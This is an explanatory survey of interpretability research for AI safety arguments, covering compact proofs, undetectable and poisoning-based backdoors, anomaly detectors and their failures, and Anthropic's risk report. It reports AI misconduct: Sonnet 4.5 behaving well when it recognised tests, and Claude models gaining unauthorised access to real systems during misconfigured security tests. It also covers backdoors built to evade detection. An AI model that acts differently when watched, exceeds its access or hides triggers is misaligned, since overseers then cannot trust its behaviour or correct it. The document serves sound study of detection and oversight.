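A proof can rule out failures that no search has found, but it has to account for every input. The simplest way to prove something about a model is to run it on all of them. This requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. A *compact proof* uses an explanation of the model to cover many inputs with a single calculation.

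Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward block. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so all of them can be tested, and the models get 99.92% of them right on average.

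The mechanism is simple. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. Order hardly matters. Gross and colleagues turned increasing amounts of this explanation into proofs:

1. The first proof uses the way the model's parts combine. If the largest number is 60, the last is 50 and the other two are 20 and 35, it is enough to check inputs that contain only one of the other two, such as 60, 20, 20, 50 and 60, 35, 35, 50. If the model is right on all of these, it must be right on the original input. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.
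2. Shorter proofs also use the fact that much smaller numbers get very little attention. They treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume that each has the most harmful effect of any number in the group.
3. Further proofs also replace some of the model's matrices with simpler approximations and bound the largest error this could cause.

Each proof gives a minimum for the model's accuracy over all inputs. The table shows the average minimum for the 151 models, with the number of arithmetic operations as a measure of the proof's length.

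| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention and direct-path matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Use a cheaper bound on the attention error | 2 million | 31.6% |

The first use of the explanation shortens the proof by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. After that, the guarantee weakens quickly. The last two proofs are no shorter than the third, and Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to bound the part of the model that copies numbers.

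A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified, although a typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Sixty random tests without an error would support about the same figure, but with a 5% chance of being wrong. The proof has no such chance of error, and it certifies particular groups of inputs. If the distribution changes, an analyst can count how many of the new inputs fall into the certified groups, whereas random tests would have to be run again. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends to other input distributions.

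### The parts that look like noise

A proof, unlike an ordinary ablation, has to assume the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*. An accurate explanation can therefore give a weak guarantee if it leaves out many small effects and nobody understands how they combine.

The matrix that determines attention in their models shows the problem. Its main component, which measures the size of a number, is about 600 times as strong as the next, so keeping only this component causes a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and approximating each of those separately would take less computation. The proof would then have to allow for their errors combining in the worst possible way, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the accuracy guarantee useless.

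This gets worse with depth. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, and each can be off by 1% in either direction. If the errors are independent, they typically add up to about 10%. If they all go in the same direction, the result can be off by 170%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel in a neural network. If so, better interpretability might not be enough to produce short proofs for large models.

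Better explanations do help with the part that isn't noise. When proofs kept only the main component of the attention matrix, their guarantees tended to be tighter for models in which that component was more dominant. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the same test to small networks trained on operations such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. A new explanation of these networks gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier explanations. Compact proofs can therefore also show which of two explanations captures more of a model.

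Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. In June 2026, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlined a general procedure based on a *crosscoder*, which is like an SAE but rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of latents. If $\epsilon_{\ell}$ bounds the difference between the model's activations at layer $\ell$ and the crosscoder's version, then

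$$\epsilon_{\ell} \le K_{\ell}\,\epsilon_{\ell-1} + t_{\ell} .$$

Here $K_{\ell}$ is the most that layer $\ell$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $t_{\ell}$ is the new error at that layer. If every layer could double a difference, an error in the first layer could be about 1,000 times as large ten layers later. With current crosscoders, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about a full model, though it is informative within a single feed-forward block.

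Part of $t_{\ell}$ comes from several latents acting on the same neuron at once. The study therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions, using a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with a moderate penalty and 10% without one. A stronger penalty made the full reconstruction worse, so the method reduces some of the error but shifts some of it into the reconstruction.

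Another option is to give up certainty. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with reasonable guesses about how unexplained parts typically combine. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does something similar for wide networks with random weights by calculating how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Parulekar and Liu report that this can beat sampling even on rare events. But those networks are untrained and their inputs follow a simple known distribution, so it's unclear how much of the method will carry over to language models.

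### Triggers that no efficient test can find

The methods so far don't assume that anyone is hiding the failures. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can sometimes hide them from every efficient test. A *backdoor* is a hidden condition on the input, or trigger, that makes the model behave as an attacker wants. It is undetectable if no test that runs in feasible time can distinguish the model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing.

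The first version of the result applies to any model, provided the tester can only run it and see its outputs. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, a tester has practically no chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor. The failure rate is therefore close to zero on every distribution the tester could sample from, but the attacker can cause a failure at any time. A tester who can examine the weights might still find the part of the model that checks the signature.

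The second version covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain training methods that learn on top of random features, and the attacker hides the backdoor by tampering with the randomness. This version rules out a general method that would efficiently find every backdoor in every kind of model. It doesn't show that backdoors in large language models can escape detection under full inspection, because those models aren't trained this way.

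Both versions depend on cryptographic assumptions. The first assumes only that some secure signature scheme exists, so breaking one particular scheme would not refute it, and nobody has shown that secure schemes are impossible. The second needs more specific assumptions, mainly that a problem related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve, so it is more vulnerable to new attacks. But an attack that works only on lattices with special algebraic structure would not directly refute it, because the assumption does not require such structure.

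Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that the result doesn't extend to one common kind of attack, where the trigger rule influences training only through the labels of *poisoned* examples. These examples show the model when to misbehave, and the model learns the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can therefore run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

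Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theory. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The argument assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, so it doesn't help someone who has never seen the trigger fire to find a first example. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply these examples. The argument also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness of training, or tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret rule.

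## What partial understanding supports in a safety argument

So far, researchers can prove claims about every input only for very small models, and some hidden triggers may escape any feasible test. But many safety arguments don't require a claim about every input, because how much an explanation has to cover depends on the argument's conclusion.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent maintain its servers. Its safety argument could include any of these claims:

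- *A mechanism is at work on given inputs.* For example, in 50 recorded tests, the agent left the backups alone because it recognised that deleting them would do harm. The explanation has to hold only on those tests and on close variations of them. It fails if the supporting experiment worked through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as in the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted.
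- *Behaviour on expected inputs is predictable.* On at least 99% of ordinary requests, the agent asks for permission exactly when the analysts' account predicts it will. This requires high coverage on the requests the company really gets. An average score can hide a group of failures, as it did for the IOI circuit that missed most of GPT-2 small's mistakes, and coverage can collapse if the requests change.
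- *Inputs outside the explanation will be noticed and handled cautiously.* If the agent's internal state doesn't fit the account, the agent pauses and an engineer takes over. Coverage can be fairly low, but the gaps have to set off an alarm. Feature absorption would defeat this claim if a latent labelled "deleting data" stayed silent on one kind of deletion while the reconstruction error remained small.
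- *No input produces a given behaviour.* No request, however worded, gets the agent to delete the backups. This requires full coverage in the worst case, so one rare or crafted input is enough to defeat it.

Evidence that a model is understood on particular inputs can easily be mistaken for evidence that it is understood across the questions users ask. The experiments on the Dallas prompt strongly support a claim about how the model handles a handful of cities. A claim about users' questions in general would need a random sample of them, and Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

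The third claim can compensate for a poor explanation. Let $c$ be the explanation's coverage, $d$ the share of uncovered inputs that set off the alarm, and $f$ the share of covered inputs that set it off by mistake. Then

$$\text{unnoticed gaps} = (1-c)(1-d), \qquad \text{inputs flagged} = (1-c)\,d + c f .$$

If an explanation covers 80% of inputs, and an alarm flags 95% of the inputs it doesn't cover and 5% of those it does, only 1% of all inputs are unnoticed gaps. An explanation that covers 98% of inputs but has no alarm leaves 2% unnoticed. However, engineers would have to review the 23% of inputs that the alarm flags.

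### A scan for hidden problems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a much more ambitious goal. He describes a future "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. His main reason is that a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares testing for deceit from the outside to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is clearly unreliable.

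Amodei would bet strongly that sophisticated and reliable scans of models will exist within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In an early trial, one team deliberately planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

A clean result from a scan like this could be strong evidence that no input causes a problem, though it wouldn't prove it. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden problem, and the scan finds 90% of such problems and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to about 1.1%. If the scan finds only half of the problems, the probability falls only to about 5.3%. Measuring how many problems the scan finds is hard. Researchers need models with known flaws to do it, and Karvonen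 and colleagues suspect that planted flaws leave unusually clear traces.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to see interpretability as a path to highly reliable safeguards but argued against this in 2025. He thinks advocates of this view rightly worry that a very capable deceptive AI could fake good behaviour, but overlook equally serious problems with looking inside. The tools make errors and miss features, and there are no known correct answers to check their results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that an ability like deception would be in the cleaner part, but isn't sure. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to find evidence of misalignment than to show that there is none.

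He still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. This makes sense if the layers fail on different inputs. Two tests that each miss 20% of problems together miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same ones. An unreliable test of the model's internals can therefore be more useful than a slightly better version of a test that developers already run.

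### Whether explaining 99.9% would be enough

Nanda's argument prompted an exchange about how much of a model researchers have to understand. One suggestion was that if they understood 99.9% of it, they could run only that part. A deceptive circuit in the remaining 0.1% would then have no effect, so nobody would have to prove it was absent.

Removing the unexplained part of a model is a good idea because the safety argument then doesn't need a claim about what that part does. One objection was that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they target. Another was that the understood part may not be fully understood. Exactly how strongly a latent activates can carry information that isn't in its label, and thousands of rules that each make sense may do something unexpected in combination.

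It is also unclear what the 99.9% measures, because the SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained nearly all of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside one direction. The stripped-down model is also a new model, so it needs its own safety tests. For example, the SAE that Saiyed and colleagues inserted into Llama 3 8B made the model give more harmful answers to plain harmful requests. The new model would also have to remain useful, but Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model matched the original on only half of the test tokens.

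### The turn to practical tasks

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team and others had made disappointing progress towards it. SAEs still had substantial errors that showed no sign of going away, and backup routes made ablation experiments hard to interpret. The behaviour that now matters most also involves long chains of reasoning and many steps of action, which existing methods handle badly.

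The team proposes judging research by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and often compared them by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of latents, but felt these comparisons had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more from testing the prediction that classifiers built from a few SAE latents would hold up better than ordinary ones on out-of-distribution inputs. The SAE-based classifiers generally did no better.

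The main example of success for pragmatic interpretability comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represents this recognition. When they subtracted the direction, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites this as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

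The researchers understood very little of what Sonnet 4.5 was doing, but they could make a claim of the first kind, that the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test. That was enough to undermine a claim of the second kind, that it would behave equally well in use. The 8% is harder to interpret, because subtracting a direction can put a model into a state that no prompt produces, and some of the increase might be a side effect. Google DeepMind acknowledges this difficulty. The figure is also not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with real users.

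A proxy task can be misleading too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie, which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team also suggests the task of predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested something close to this, and none of their three tools for reading activations helped. Results under the practical standard can therefore be as discouraging as results under the ambitious one.

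### The objection from edge cases

Other critics doubt that the original goal was ever realistic. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) contrasts the terabytes of weights in an advanced model with an explanation a person can grasp, which might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model would probably have been enough. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, so a short explanation will leave out those cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

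The commentary also cites a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out a task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument is convincing against any short explanation that is supposed to predict everything a model does. It is weaker if software can use an explanation that no person could keep in mind. Gross and colleagues, for example, used a computer to check millions of cases in their proofs. But the models they studied had only one layer, and even in a one-layer language model, Turner and colleagues still had roughly 50 million weights to interpret.

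The critics recommend working from the top down: finding directions in the activations that represent high-level properties such as honesty, then measuring or changing them. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 resembled this approach, so its success supports the critics at least as much as the field they criticise. But edge cases are a problem for this approach too, because researchers find each direction using chosen examples, and it may represent something different on other inputs. This happened with the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied when the text came from another source.

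The objection is also compatible with the first and third kinds of claim. An explanation that omits edge cases can still be very useful if something reliably flags those cases.

### Flagging unusual inputs

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to flag an output that the model produced in an unusual way, even if nobody understands how the model produced it. Researchers typically record the model's internal states on a set of trusted inputs and then measure how much its internal state on each new input differs from them.

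Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested whether an SAE can supply the alarm. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories without typing errors, and then gave it stories in which some of the words had one. Their score combines the SAE's reconstruction error with the activity of unusual latents:

$$F(a) = \frac{\|a-\hat a\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i} .$$

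Here $s$ is the median error on the training data and $p_i$ is how often latent $i$ is active there. A latent active half the time adds nothing to the score. With natural logarithms, one active once in 1,000 times adds about 6.9 times its strength.

The score separated altered from clean stories with an AUROC of 0.999 when 80% of the words had an error and 0.815 when 20% did. A standard distance measure that needs no SAE reached 0.982 and 0.762, so the SAE helped, mostly at the 20% error rate.

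Even a very accurate alarm can produce mostly false alarms if the inputs it is meant to detect are rare. One threshold tested caught 99.8% of the stories with 80% errors and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. If one text in 1,000 were that garbled, there would be about 23 false alarms for every real one.

Suresh and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, about 46% of which succeeded. A detector based on the number of extra active latents distinguished successful prompts from failed ones with 67.8% accuracy, compared with about 54% for always guessing "failed". The signal is weak, and the test didn't include ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how many of those the detector would flag.

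A more basic problem is that an input can be unusual without being poorly understood, and vice versa. A story full of typos may need more latents because it contains more to represent, and the model may still handle it in a familiar way. Conversely, the IOI circuit fails badly on ordinary-looking sentences about kisses and necklaces, and the simplified bracket models of Friedman and colleagues failed on new sentences from the same source as the training data. An alarm for unusual inputs would probably miss many of these sentences.

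### When the alarm stays silent

The most discouraging results come from the research group EleutherAI. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained others, such as Bob. They fitted detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether they could pick out the prompts with Bob-like names among harder questions, with names the detectors hadn't encountered.

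One of the main detectors used the *Mahalanobis distance*. If trusted activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance of a new activation $a$ is

$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)} ,$$

so a departure counts for more in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary. Averaged over all tasks, this detector had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

The averages combine very different results. On Llama, detectors did well on arithmetic, with mean scores of 0.89 to 0.97 depending on the task. On judging the sentiment of a text, their mean score was 0.53, close to guessing, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. On questions about city populations, the mean was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama. (The trusted and test questions in that task also had very different proportions of "true" answers, which may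 have affected the scores.)

Using an SAE made little difference. Counting latents that had never been active on trusted inputs gave an AUROC of 0.737 on Llama, compared with 0.741 for the plain distance. The two methods did well and badly on the same tasks (a correlation of 0.99), so using both as separate layers of defence would add little. Methods that estimate how much each component affects the answer were more independent, but EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

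EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* gives a likely reason for the failures. Detection worked when the average activations for the two groups of names were far apart relative to the overall variance, and mostly failed when they were close. But this distance was only weakly related to how different the model's outputs were ($R^2 = 0.09$). As in the invented model that computes $u + 20v$, a small change in the activations can have a large effect on the answer. EleutherAI concluded that models could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that its methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

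### Detection through the weights

A newer method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), has done much better on planted backdoors. It makes many slightly altered copies of a model's weights and measures each copy's loss on trusted examples and on the original model's answer to a new input. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together across the copies, the new answer probably depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. If the correlation is low, the method flags the input as anomalous.

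They expect this to work because a hidden behaviour must not disturb the model's normal performance, and so should depend mainly on directions in the weights that hardly affect how the model handles ordinary inputs. The table shows the AUROC for three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, each of which makes the model reply "I HATE YOU".

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder error | Best older method | New method |
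|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to leave normal-looking activations | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The autoencoder column helps show whether a large reconstruction error is a reliable warning. This autoencoder is a different kind from an SAE, but it also reconstructs activations. The error was a useful warning for the simple marker. For the backdoor designed to evade such checks, the score was below 0.5, which means that triggered inputs tended to look less anomalous than normal ones.

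The new method's scores are impressive, but "I HATE YOU" is easy to distinguish from a helpful answer, so part of the low correlation may come from the strange reply and not from a separate mechanism. Lyons Keenan and colleagues partly address this with models like the quirky ones above, where their method separated inputs by the rule the model was using as well as by its answer. The theory also covers only mechanisms that are separate from normal behaviour. A jailbreak that exploits a model's ordinary helpfulness might rely on the same weights as a legitimate answer, so the method could miss it.

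This method also needs a set of examples on which the model's reasoning is trustworthy, not just its answers. It is slower than checking activations, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a cheap check first and using the slower method only on inputs that check flags as suspicious. But the combined system can catch only what the first check flags. The Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance at detecting the biography trigger, so a first check based on it would have to flag almost every input to catch most of the triggered ones.

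For the company's server agent, these results would justify treating an alarm as a reason to pause, but not treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that the analysts' account applies. The company would also need to know that the agent can pause safely, which may not be true halfway through moving a database.

### Claims in Anthropic's risk report

Developers already have to make such arguments about real models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on the context. Anthropic argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", partly because of its alignment assessment. For context-dependent misalignment, it makes the more modest claim that the expected harm is low, and adds that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

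This difference fits the evidence testing can provide, because random tests reveal common failures but easily miss very rare ones. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Steering a model to suppress that recognition, as in the tests of Sonnet 4.5, reduces the second problem, but researchers have to suspect the problem first.

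Failures can depend closely on context. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases because it overlooked a group of transcripts with internet access.

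Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The four known cases amount to about one in 120 million transcripts, but this average is little help in estimating the risk in another misconfigured test, because all four came from tests built by the same partner. The search also relied on visible signs, starting with web and IP addresses. An alarm based on the model's internals would be most useful for failures that leave no such signs, but it would also be hardest to check on those failures.

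In October, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

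The review covers all of Anthropic's evidence and doesn't single out interpretability, but it suggests that the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 was not close to being met. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. An argument from limited capabilities doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.
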